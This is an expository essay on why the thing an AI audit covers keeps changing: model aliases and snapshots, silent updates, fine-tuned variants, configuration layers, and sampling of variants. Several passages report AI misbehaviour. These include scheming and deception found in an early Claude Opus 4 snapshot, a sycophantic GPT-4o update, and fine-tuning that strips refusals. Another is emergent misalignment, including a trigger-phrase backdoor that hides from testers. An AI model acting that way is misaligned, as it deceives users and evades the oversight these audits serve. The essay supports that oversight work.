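# Instability of the Audited Object in AI Audits

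## How an audit fixes its subject and period

In an audit, a qualified outsider gathers evidence about a defined subject, compares it with a set of requirements and writes a conclusion that others can rely on. Accountants have audited company accounts for well over a century, and similar work now covers food plants, aircraft makers, computer services and company statements about pollution. Auditing is still new in artificial intelligence (AI), where outside testers examine some models before release and a few have begun to review developers' safety work.

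In these audits, the audited object (the thing an audit's conclusion is about) keeps changing, a problem that is milder in older kinds of audit. A developer may replace the model behind a product, rewrite the instructions that steer it or loosen a filter in the week after the auditor signs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for audits of the most capable AI systems and their makers, that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They describe the assessments outsiders had carried out by December 2025 as one-off snapshots. Companies frequently updated their systems without letting outsiders reassess the risk.

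### What the auditor settles before testing

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is a widely used international standard for audits of anything other than past financial results. It was written for professional accountants by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which calls this kind of work an "assurance engagement". If one of the standard's preconditions is missing and the client cannot fix the problem, the auditor must decline the job unless the law requires her to take it.

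The board distinguishes the underlying subject matter from the information produced by measuring it. If a developer publishes a claim that its model gives little help to hackers, the claim is information about the underlying subject matter, which is what the model can actually do for a hacker. An auditor may accept only a subject that she can identify and that she or someone else can evaluate consistently. This condition applies however thorough the audit is, so an auditor who cannot say which version of a system she tested does not solve the problem by offering less assurance.

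The auditor then needs criteria, the benchmarks against which she judges the subject. ICAEW, the British accountancy body, gives examples: international accounting standards for a set of accounts, an established control framework for a company's internal controls, a law or contract for a question of compliance, or, less formally, a company's own code of conduct. The IAASB wants criteria to be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable and reliable, meaning that different auditors using them in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of what people expect do not qualify. AI audits are weak on criteria even before the system changes. Brundage and colleagues concede that there is no universally accepted set of audit criteria for the most capable AI systems, and no set that is detailed enough.

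ISO 19011, the International Organization for Standardization's guide to auditing management systems, defines scope in its 2018 edition as the extent and boundaries of an audit. Scope generally covers locations, functions, organisational units, activities and processes, as well as the time period. A client may ask for a narrow scope, often for good reasons, but the IAASB sets limits on this. In its example, a company hires an auditor to report on a few programmes with good environmental results. The auditor should consider whether a report on only those programmes meets her readers' needs, and whether the company is leaving out bigger programmes with worse results. If a client restricts the work so much that the auditor expects to reach no conclusion, she should normally refuse it.

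The level of assurance indicates how thoroughly the auditor investigated. With reasonable assurance, she gives the opinion that the company complied with the law in all material respects. Limited assurance takes less work, and she says only that nothing came to her attention to suggest the company had failed to comply. AI auditors have begun to propose finer scales of assurance.

Finally, an error or omission is material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the decisions readers make using the information. Materiality depends on what those readers need, so it doesn't change with the depth of the audit. Errors that are immaterial individually can be material together, so auditors often test to a lower threshold than the one they finally apply. In discussions of AI audits, a "material change" is a related but separate idea. It means a change to the audited object so large that nobody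 can keep relying on the earlier conclusion without new work. Accountants have long experience judging material errors, but much less judging whether a new version of a chatbot is still the same one for a reader's purposes.

The auditor and client put the terms in writing, and the auditor reviews them if the audit is repeated. She can revise her plan as she learns more. But if she can't get the evidence she needs, she cannot quietly switch to a less demanding engagement.

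### A date or a period

A conclusion can cover one moment or a period of time. The IAASB lists this among the characteristics of a subject that affect how precisely it can be measured and how persuasive the evidence will be. It suggests that the report identify the date or period covered and any changes in the subject that make one period hard to compare with the next.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) makes the same distinction in SOC 2 reports, which cloud and software companies commission to show customers how they protect data. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion, as of a single date, on the company's description of its system and on whether the design of its controls suits their purpose. A Type 2 report adds an opinion on whether the controls worked throughout a period, often six or twelve months. For example, a company may require two engineers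 to approve every software release. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the auditor reads the rule and checks that the approval tool is in place that day. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, she also samples releases from across the six months and checks that each has two approvals.

A June report of either type does not cover July. The IAASB suggests that an auditor of internal controls may want to tell readers this, because conditions change and compliance can slip. She must consider events up to the date of her report and respond if a fact surfaces later that might have led her to amend it, but she has no duty to keep testing. In practice, customers still read a June report in September, usually without harm, because a company's controls in September tend to resemble those in June. But readers infer that resemblance themselves, without any assurance from the auditor.

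A small example from financial auditing shows how much these habits lean on a well-behaved subject. A wholesaler's accounts put its stock at 10,000 cartons on 31 December. The auditor cannot visit until 9 January, when she counts 9,400. Delivery notes show that 1,100 cartons have arrived since the new year, and dispatch notes show that 1,700 have left. She takes away the arrivals and adds back the departures:

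9,400 − 1,100 + 1,700 = 10,000

The auditor has confirmed that the accounts were right for a date when she was not at the warehouse. She could do this because the cartons that stayed there did not change, those that moved left a paper record, and quantities of cartons can be added and subtracted. An AI developer can keep an equally complete log of its changes, and an auditor can use it to learn what changed and when. But she cannot subtract the effect of a new filter from today's test results to find out how the system behaved in December. She would have to run the December version again, which is possible only if the developer still has it and can rebuild everything that surrounded it.

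### The parts of an AI system

The central part of a modern AI system is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment of training, and a developer usually has many of them. Training an existing model further produces a fine-tuned variant with its own weights.

The configuration is the full set of choices about how to run a model's weights. Suppose a customer types a question into a company's chat product. Software may first pass the question through a filter that looks for dangerous requests. A router then picks one of several models to answer and decides how much computing effort to spend. That model receives the question along with a system prompt, standing instructions that the customer normally does not see. Longer jobs use a scaffold, software that lets the model plan, call tools such as a search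 engine and work through many steps. Benchmark makers often call it a harness. A second filter may check the answer before the customer sees it. The filters are part of the safeguards, which also include access limits and monitoring users for signs of abuse.

Brundage and colleagues list further things that can vary: memory, personalisation for individual users, the databases from which the system retrieves facts, limits on how fast a customer may send requests, and the processing of answers after they are generated. Routing rules may also differ between groups of users or times of day. Two customers of the same product may therefore be using different systems on the same afternoon without knowing it.

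An auditor must be able to evaluate her subject consistently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how members of the Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, work with outside assessors. An outsider who wants to repeat a developer's test may need a near-identical version of the model and complete records of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and these are often hard to obtain. Small differences in wording can change the results, as can the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Even when everything matches, the same model may answer the same question differently twice. The developers are well placed to know about these difficulties, though they also have some interest in stressing how hard outside checking is. A tester can manage the randomness by repeating a test many times and reporting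 how the results spread. An unrecorded change of configuration is a worse problem, because repeating the test can't reveal which system produced the earlier result.

### Four things an audit can be about

An auditor can draw the boundary of the audited object in at least four places. The narrowest object is a set of weights, which she can identify exactly by the file's digital fingerprint. But she can only learn about weights by running them in some configuration, so a claim about "the model" depends on assumptions about prompts, tools and effort. Testers can make use of this by choosing a configuration without safeguards, to see how severe the harm could be if those safeguards failed.

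The next is a configured system, which consists of named weights and a stated list of prompts, tools, safeguards and settings. Most test results describe this object, whether or not this is stated in the report.

Users, however, buy a service that keeps its name while its contents change. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin et al., 2024) uses the early history of ChatGPT as an example. In less than a year, the service moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then added image input through GPT-4V and image generation through DALL-E 3. An audit of the first version would by then have described a system that had largely been replaced, although the service was still called ChatGPT.

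The widest object is the company, with all its models, computing hardware, staff and decision-making.

| Audited object | How an auditor identifies it | What ends the match with her report |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A fingerprint of the file | Any further training |
| Configured system | The weights plus a list of prompts, tools, safeguards and settings | Further training, or a change to anything on the list |
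| Service | A product name and an audit period | A model or setting outside the range she examined |
| Company | The organisation and its models, hardware and procedures | New kinds of work, undisclosed systems, weaker procedures |

Objects lower in the table survive more changes but are harder to evaluate. An auditor can say exactly which weights she tested, but a report on them may be out of date by the time it appears. A company lasts for years, but two auditors could spend months inside the same one and reach different conclusions. Manheim and colleagues favour auditing the development process as well as the product, as inspectors do for medicines and nuclear power, where examining the finished product alone does not show whether it is safe. Their argument is strong when the danger arises during development, as with tampered training data that leaves no visible trace in the finished model.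 It is less useful to a customer who wants to know whether the product she is using today will give her bad advice.

### True findings that mislead

The choice of object matters because readers usually read a report about one system as a report about the developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a partial or simplified object as if it were enough to judge the overall risk, and they describe four ways it can happen. Readers can make this error even when the finding itself is true.

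Portfolio blindness is the mistake of auditing a developer's most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as representative of the rest. Developers of leading models also keep checkpoints, research models, previews for partners, variants tuned for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than anything on sale. The flagship product may be well controlled while a riskier system runs elsewhere in the company. Accountants face the same problem with a company's environmental programmes, though model variants may be harder to list than those programmes, which are fairly easy to identify.

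Configuration drift happens when a model's weights stay the same but the system around them changes. For example, the developer might turn on a new tool, relax a filter's threshold, or send some users' questions to another model. Each change can look small but still affect how easily someone could misuse the system. The tested system can also differ from the public one from the first day, if the auditor tested a staging version (a copy set up for trials) and nobody checked that the two matched.

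A third error is to assume that a system is safe because its parts are. Brundage and colleagues call safety "non-compositional", meaning that the safety of the parts does not automatically carry over to what people build from them. A model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still contribute to harm inside a scaffold that chains many tool calls over a long task. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk from a model with worrying abilities low. The warehouse method fails most plainly here, because an auditor who has checked every component separately still has to test the assembled system.

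The fourth, boundary mismatch, concerns security. A company may protect its public interface well, with passwords, rate limits and abuse monitoring, while the servers that store its model weights are less well protected. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor assessed. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen, and think other cases have gone unreported.

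Drift after testing is the only one of the four problems that takes time to develop. The other three can mislead a reader on the day the report comes out, even if the company has changed nothing. Changes still make them worse, because each new variant enlarges the portfolio and each new tool creates combinations nobody has tried.

Brundage and colleagues insist that these errors are not rare edge cases, and they conclude that the company as a whole is the best level at which to form confident conclusions. They offer reasoning and illustrations but no count of audits that went wrong, so how often the errors occur remains unknown. Their reasoning is sound on what a narrow audit can prove but less decisive about the remedy. An auditor could also avoid most of these errors by wording her conclusion tightly and naming what she left out, and Brundage and colleagues allow audits of single components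 so long as the auditor relates the result to the larger picture. The remaining disagreement is about how readers treat a stated scope. Narrow audits do little damage if readers respect it, but careful wording will not help if they take a clean report on one product as a verdict on its maker.

### The claim about lasting audit knowledge

Much of the hope for AI auditing rests on dividing the work between auditors and subject experts. The IAASB distinguishes assurance skills, such as planning, gathering and weighing evidence, and reporting, from expertise in the subject. An experienced auditor can therefore audit a hospital with a doctor's help and, by the same logic, an AI developer with the help of machine-learning specialists. The specialists' methods will become outdated quickly. Manheim and colleagues doubted in 2024 that audit standards written then would suffice a year later, and the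 Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 that methods of outside assessment were still evolving and that technical standards for capability tests were lacking. Knowledge of how to run an audit is supposed to last much longer. Brundage and colleagues take roughly this view. They expect the risks that audits cover to change, while independence from the client and care with confidential material stay much the same.

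Scoping depends on the subject of the audit in a way that independence does not, even though the IAASB treats it as part of planning and auditors learn it as a craft that they carry from one industry to the next. An auditor can refuse a client's gifts without knowing what the client makes, but to draw a boundary around a system she needs to know what will count as the same system tomorrow and whether one part of it can represent the others.

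An accountant could fairly reply that the existing rules already allow for change. Under them, auditors treat planning as continuous, take a fresh look at the terms of recurring work, and can warn that past results may not hold. Type 2 reports exist because controls operate over time. On this view, AI audits need the same rules, applied more often and with better technical help. The opposing view is that those rules work because change elsewhere is mostly slow, or leaves records from which an auditor can reconstruct what she missed. The accountant's view is hardest to defend when a developer keeps an honest and complete log of every change, and an auditor reads all of it but still cannot tell whether last month's conclusion holds.

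## Model updates and fine-tuned variants

An auditor could identify a model's weights file by its fingerprint, but few people outside the developer see that file. Customers, journalists and most outside testers identify a model by its name, and the developer can change the weights at any time without changing the name.

### Names, aliases and snapshots

Developers pre-train a chat model to predict text, then post-train it to shape how it behaves with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training. Engineers first train the model on good answers written by people or by other models. They then run reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like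 it. Engineers change the model's behavior when they add a signal or give an existing one more influence.

OpenAI can repeat a model's post-training without repeating its pre-training. It did this for five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in the year after the model's launch in May 2024. Users knew every version as GPT-4o.

Programmers have more control than ChatGPT users because each request they send through the application programming interface (API) specifies which model should answer it. A snapshot is a version that the developer has frozen under its own identifier, which often contains a date. An alias is a name that the developer can move from one snapshot to another. OpenAI's *Changelog*, its public log of changes to the API, shows that on 13 January 2026 the company pointed the alias gpt-realtime-mini, which names a small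 voice model, at a snapshot from December 2025. Requests for gpt-realtime-mini then ran on different weights, while requests for gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06 still ran on the old ones.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to work in a similar way. In 2025, its *Models overview* said that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of the snapshot's release. Anthropic changed its naming with the Claude 4.6 generation. A name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 has no date and looks like an alias, but it identifies one fixed snapshot, which Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* notes is commonly misunderstood. The older name claude-sonnet-4-5 looks much the same but is an alias. An auditor who reports either name needs to know which naming scheme applies to say what she tested.

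Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a fixed model name. It defines "configuration" more narrowly than an auditor would, because it says the router, the safety classifiers and the logic for choosing each word may all change, and that these changes may slightly alter what users see. The promise about weights is useful, but outsiders have to take it on trust. Customers see only the model's answers, so they cannot compute a hash of the weights file, and statistical tests on those answers can give only indirect evidence of whether the weights have changed.

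People who use a chat product rather than the API usually cannot choose a model snapshot. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, conversations begun with it continued automatically on newer models, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. A user who returned to an old conversation might therefore have received the next answer from a different model.

Products with different names can also share the same weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two products as the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is on general sale, while Mythos is available only to users Anthropic has approved. A test of what the weights can do could therefore cover both products, but a test of the safeguards could cover only one.

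### One developer's releases in 2026

The table below lists OpenAI's changes to its text models in the API from January to November 2026. It leaves out audio, image and video models, and changes to price, speed and access. All the entries come from OpenAI except the last, which comes from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' announcements.

| Date (2026) | Released under a new name | Changed under an existing name |
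|---|---|---|
| 14 January | GPT-5.2-Codex | |
| 10 February | | gpt-5.2-chat-latest moved to a newer model |
| 24 February | GPT-5.3-Codex | |
| 3 March | gpt-5.3-chat-latest | |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro | |
| 13 March | | GPT-5.4: repair to image input |
| 16 March | | gpt-5.3-chat-latest moved to a newer model |
| 17 March | GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano | |
| 24 April | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Pro | |
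| 5 May | chat-latest | |
| 28 May | | chat-latest moved to a newer model |
| 24 June | | chat-latest moved to a newer model |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | |
| 6 August | | chat-latest moved to a newer model |
| 7 August | GPT-5.6 Cyber (approved users) | |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | |
| 25 September | | GPT-6 Sol and Luna: repair to image input |
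| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | |
| 7 October | | chat-latest moved to a newer model |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | |
| 30 October | GPT-6 Rosalind (approved users) | |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol (reported by TecAdmin) | |

OpenAI made changes on 24 dates in about ten months, or roughly once every two weeks. The name stayed the same on eight of those dates. An audit period from January to June would include twelve of the dates, and even a report covering a single month would usually include at least one.

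Log entries for updates under existing model names are harder for an auditor to use than entries for new releases. OpenAI tells programmers to expect regular updates to chat-latest and recommends other models for serious use, but the log doesn't explain what each new version does differently. For some of the same updates, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a short description. The February update made answers more measured in tone, the 16 March update cut teaser phrases, and the May update reduced overlong answers and bullet points. An auditor who had tested the February version for dangerous medical advice would learn from these notes that the model's style had changed, but not whether her result still held.

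On 25 September, three days after GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna went on sale, OpenAI fixed a bug that had weakened their ability to understand images. It advised customers whose work involved images to rerun their evaluations, since results from image tests run before the fix were correct only for a version that no longer existed. In March, OpenAI had fixed what it called a small bug in GPT-5.4's image input and told customers they did not need to do anything. In both cases, the developer decided how much the change mattered and whether to recommend new tests.

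The log entry for 3 February is fully informative. In it, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 was running about 40% faster and that the weights had not changed. An auditor would want OpenAI to state in every entry whether the weights had changed.

### What an update can do

Silent updates first drew wide attention in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In the paper's first release, accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many readers concluded that OpenAI had made the model less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "not prime", so neither was really doing the arithmetic. The share of generated programs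 that ran unedited also fell, from 52% to 10%, but much of that drop came from formatting marks that the June model had begun to put around its code.

The objection is right about capability, the question most readers cared about. But the paper is still good evidence that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, and software that fed the code GPT-4 wrote straight into another program would have stopped working. An auditor has to decide whether her conclusion is about what a model can do or what it tends to do, because an update can change one without the other.

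OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed how the model tended to behave, and OpenAI published a detailed account of it. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

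OpenAI then reviewed the combined model. It generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and chose to launch.

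OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. Within a week, a GPT-4o user could have encountered the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with an altered prompt, and the old weights again, all under the same name in the menu.

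The episode shows that auditors can miss a problem with an update if they only review the developer's own tests. An auditor on 23 April could have confirmed that OpenAI had run every planned test and that the results were good. She could have found the problem only by taking the testers' vague unease seriously or by running her own test for sycophancy. OpenAI had also expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce the change in advance, and its release notes contained too little detail. Afterwards it concluded that no launch is small, and promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behavioural problems block a launch, and to tell users about subtle changes as well as large ones.

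Weeks later, on 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was rolling back another update, a snapshot of the smaller reasoning model o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. The company had meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but its automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags. Monitoring caught the problem faster than any periodic audit could have. It worked because someone had already decided to count content flags, whereas nobody had set up a comparable count for flattery in April.

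### The tested model and the released one

Outside testers usually receive a model before release, while the developer is still training it. The developer may then release a different checkpoint from the one they tested.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave to selected partners because of its skill at hacking. One of AISI's tests is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a model must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps across all 10.

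AISI then received a newer checkpoint. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer checkpoint finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that the earlier checkpoint had failed to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that capabilities can jump without a new release, because later iterations of the same model can change AISI's estimates of what the best systems can do.

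That conclusion may well be true, but the two scores on The Last Ones cannot establish it. There were nine successes among twenty attempts. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, any arrangement of those nine successes among the twenty attempts would be equally likely. There are 167,960 possible arrangements, and in 62,120 of them the successes split 6 to 3 or more unevenly, in one direction or the other:

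62,120 ÷ 167,960 ≈ 0.37

This calculation is Fisher's exact test. A gap at least as wide as the one AISI saw would appear by chance about 37% of the time, far above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. After a first score of 3, the newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes out of 10 to meet that threshold. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would be expensive, because each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The Cooling Tower results are also inconclusive. If the earlier checkpoint failed all ten attempts there, the same test gives a probability of about 21%.

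The scores also don't show that the checkpoints were alike, because ten attempts each are too few to establish similarity. An auditor would need that evidence to apply April's result to the May version. Other tests suggest a real difference. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. It found that an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's model at the time, and that a later version was much stronger. The later version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. Some of the public argument over whether Anthropic had exaggerated came from people comparing different versions under one name.

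Epoch AI identifies the stronger version as the one that Anthropic's partners received on 7 April, and attributes AISI's May results to that version. The Decoder, a technology news site, likewise reported in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* that the partners had received the newer checkpoint. If so, AISI's April report described a weaker model than the one already in use, and readers at the time had no way to tell. AISI had done nothing wrong, since it tested before deployment, as governments want it to, and reported its findings under the only name the public knew.

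Developers can prevent confusion about which version of a model was tested by naming the snapshot in their system cards, the documents that report safety tests at release. Anthropic did so in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested an early snapshot and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against releasing that snapshot. Anthropic published this advice, stated that it concerned an early snapshot, and released a later one after more training. Readers could see that Apollo's finding was serious but did not concern the released model. They still had to rely largely on Anthropic for evidence that the later snapshot was better.

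Announcements often give less detail. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) notes that outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, tested the model before release. That sentence does not specify whether the evaluators had the final weights or how long they had them. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings should state the conditions under which they are valid and should lapse when those conditions no longer hold. For a test of weights, the simplest such condition is the snapshot's identifier, which the developer can publish with almost no effort.

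### Variants that other people make

The developer makes all the changes described so far, and it at least knows what it changed. Its customers and the public also modify models, and their versions can easily outnumber the developer's own.

Customers adapt general-purpose models for finance, education, medicine and engineering, since very few can afford to build their own. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg order the methods by how deeply they change the model. The shallowest methods, such as writing better prompts, adjusting a setting like temperature, or connecting the model to the customer's own documents, leave the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning goes deeper by training the model on new examples or on ratings of its answers. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular and cheap method, does this without retraining the whole network, and its product can be a small add-on file.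 The deepest method is distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a large one. The small model has entirely new weights but reproduces much of the large model's behaviour.

Hacker and Holweg are mainly concerned with when the law should treat the person who modifies a model as its new provider, but they also suggest a comparison that would help auditors. If someone keeps the base model, a tester can give it and the variant the same harmful request. If only the variant produces a harmful response, the fault probably lies in the modification. This is a sensible way to assign blame after an accident, but it is much less useful beforehand, because passing every test on the base model doesn't show how its thousands of variants will behave.

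Nobody knows how many model variants exist. Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, passed one million listed models in September 2024 and has kept growing. That total is a poor count of variants because it includes original models, duplicates, compressed copies and abandoned experiments, and omits private models. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records, for example, has good reason not to upload the result.

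How much a developer can know about variants of its models depends on how it distributes them. If customers fine-tune through the developer's own service, the developer runs the training and hosts the result, so it can give an auditor a list of variants even if it doesn't publish one. OpenAI has offered several kinds of fine-tuning this way. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and train them without telling the developer. OpenAI also published weights in August 2025, for two models called gpt-oss, which it offered to teams that wanted to run and customise them on their own equipment. Hacker and Holweg call for a new database of general-purpose models and their modifications. This would help, but it would mostly cover models whose developers were willing to register them.

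Hosted variants can also disappear. An OpenAI shutdown notice for 2026, posted on its developer forum as *Deprecation notice*, covers customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, o4-mini and two older models. When a provider shuts down a base model, the variants built on it become unavailable too, and auditors can no longer rerun old tests on them unless someone has kept the weights.

### Safety after fine-tuning

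The number of variants would matter less if they reliably kept the safe behaviour of their base model. Several experiments suggest that they don't.

In the best-known early study, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2, and then tested them on 330 harmful instructions. Fine-tuning on ten deliberately harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Training the same model on Alpaca, a public set of harmless instructions and answers that a data reviewer would not object to, also raised its rate of harmful responses from about 5% to just over 30%.

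The effect of fine-tuning on a particular variant's safety is difficult to measure. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser and colleagues repeated fine-tuning experiments with seemingly trivial changes to the procedure, and the safety scores varied surprisingly widely. An auditor who tests one variant therefore learns less than she might hope about another trained on the same data with a different random seed.

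In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The training data contained nothing about politics, violence or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave essentially no misaligned answers.

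Comparison models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered. In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. That model was misaligned when the phrase was present and looked normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have passed it.

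Betley and colleagues' result does not show that one in five customer variants is malign. They chose their eight questions to bring the effect out and found lower rates on a wider set, and few businesses train models to sabotage their users. The effect can also be reversed. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), restored a misaligned model by training it on a few hundred harmless examples. For auditors, the main implication is that the subject of a customer's training data is not a reliable guide to which behaviors need testing. The data in Betley and colleagues' experiment concerned only code, but the damage appeared in conversations unrelated to code.

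### Sampling variants

If an auditor can't test every variant and can't infer one from another, she can try what auditors of invoices do and test a random sample. Suppose a developer hosts 10,000 fine-tuned variants of one model. She draws 60 at random, runs the same safety tests on each, and finds no failures. If 5% of all the variants would fail, the chance of drawing 60 good ones in a row would be:

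0.95 × 0.95 × ... (60 times) = 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

If 5% of the fine-tuned variants in a collection would fail a test, a random sample of 60 would contain no failures less than one time in twenty. An auditor who tests 60 variants at random and finds no failures can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failing share is below about 5%. The size of the collection hardly matters, so 60 would work nearly as well for a million variants. If one of the 60 fails, the bound rises to nearly 8%. To get the bound down to 1%, she would need to test 299 variants without a failure.

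Five per cent of 10,000 is 500 variants, any of which might be giving medical advice. The bound is also on variants rather than users, and a single popular variant may serve more people than the other 9,999 combined. The auditor can allow for this by testing all the most heavily used variants and sampling from the rest. Her tests may also miss a failure in a variant she does test, as they would with the trigger phrase.

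An incomplete list is a more serious problem than any of these. Suppose the developer's list contains only 8,000 of the 10,000 variants, because one division keeps its own records. The auditor draws her sample of 60 from this list and again finds no failures. Her bound allows 400 failures among the 8,000 listed variants but does not cover the other 2,000. If those all failed, the true share could be as high as 24%. A larger sample from the same list would still exclude the missing variants, which may well be worse than average, since a team that skips registration may skip safety tests too.

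A developer that hosts its customers' variants can in principle give the auditor a complete list, which she can check against training and billing records. Her conclusion would then cover the variants on that developer's servers on the day she drew the sample. For a model with published weights, there is no complete list. She can test the fifty most downloaded variants and report on those, but she has no basis for estimating a percentage for the rest.

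## Changing prompts, tools, scaffolds and safeguards

An auditor with a complete list of a developer's weights files would still not know how the developer's products behave. The developer can change a product's configuration in an afternoon, without retraining the model, and the same weights may then behave very differently.

### What each layer can change

The system prompt is the easiest layer to edit because it is ordinary text. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic sent the same weights harmful requests in seven languages. Through the API, with no system prompt, 94.67% of the answers gave no help with the harm. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, with a nearly final version of the site's prompt, the figure was 99.53%. The share of harmful answers therefore fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. Anthropic graded strictly and counted as harmful some answers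 that discouraged drug use but included practical detail, so neither share is a rate of serious harm.

The prompt also changed how the model compared with others. Without one, it had the lowest harmless rate of the five Claude models compared, but on claude.ai it came within a hundredth of a percentage point of the best. Prompts can make behaviour worse, too. Anthropic found that the new model was more likely than other recent Claude models to contradict its stated beliefs when a system prompt steered it to, for example by claiming that the Moon landing was fake.

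Access to tools can affect performance more than a new model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Its predecessor, Fable 5, scored 63.8% with tools, which is higher than Fable 5.1 scored without them. Search engines and document stores also complicate audits because their contents change. A web page that was harmless during the audit may later contain instructions that mislead the model, and the developer's log will record no change.

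Memory is whatever the system carries over from earlier steps or conversations. A tester who opens a new account for every test never sees how the product behaves for a user with months of history.

Products that share a model often run it at different levels of computing effort. Anthropic sets Fable 5.1 to high effort by default in Claude Code, its programming tool, and to medium on claude.ai. An auditor can't assume that more effort improves results, although it usually does. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran 21,730 tests of AI agents for their *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), and higher effort lowered accuracy in most of the cases they compared.

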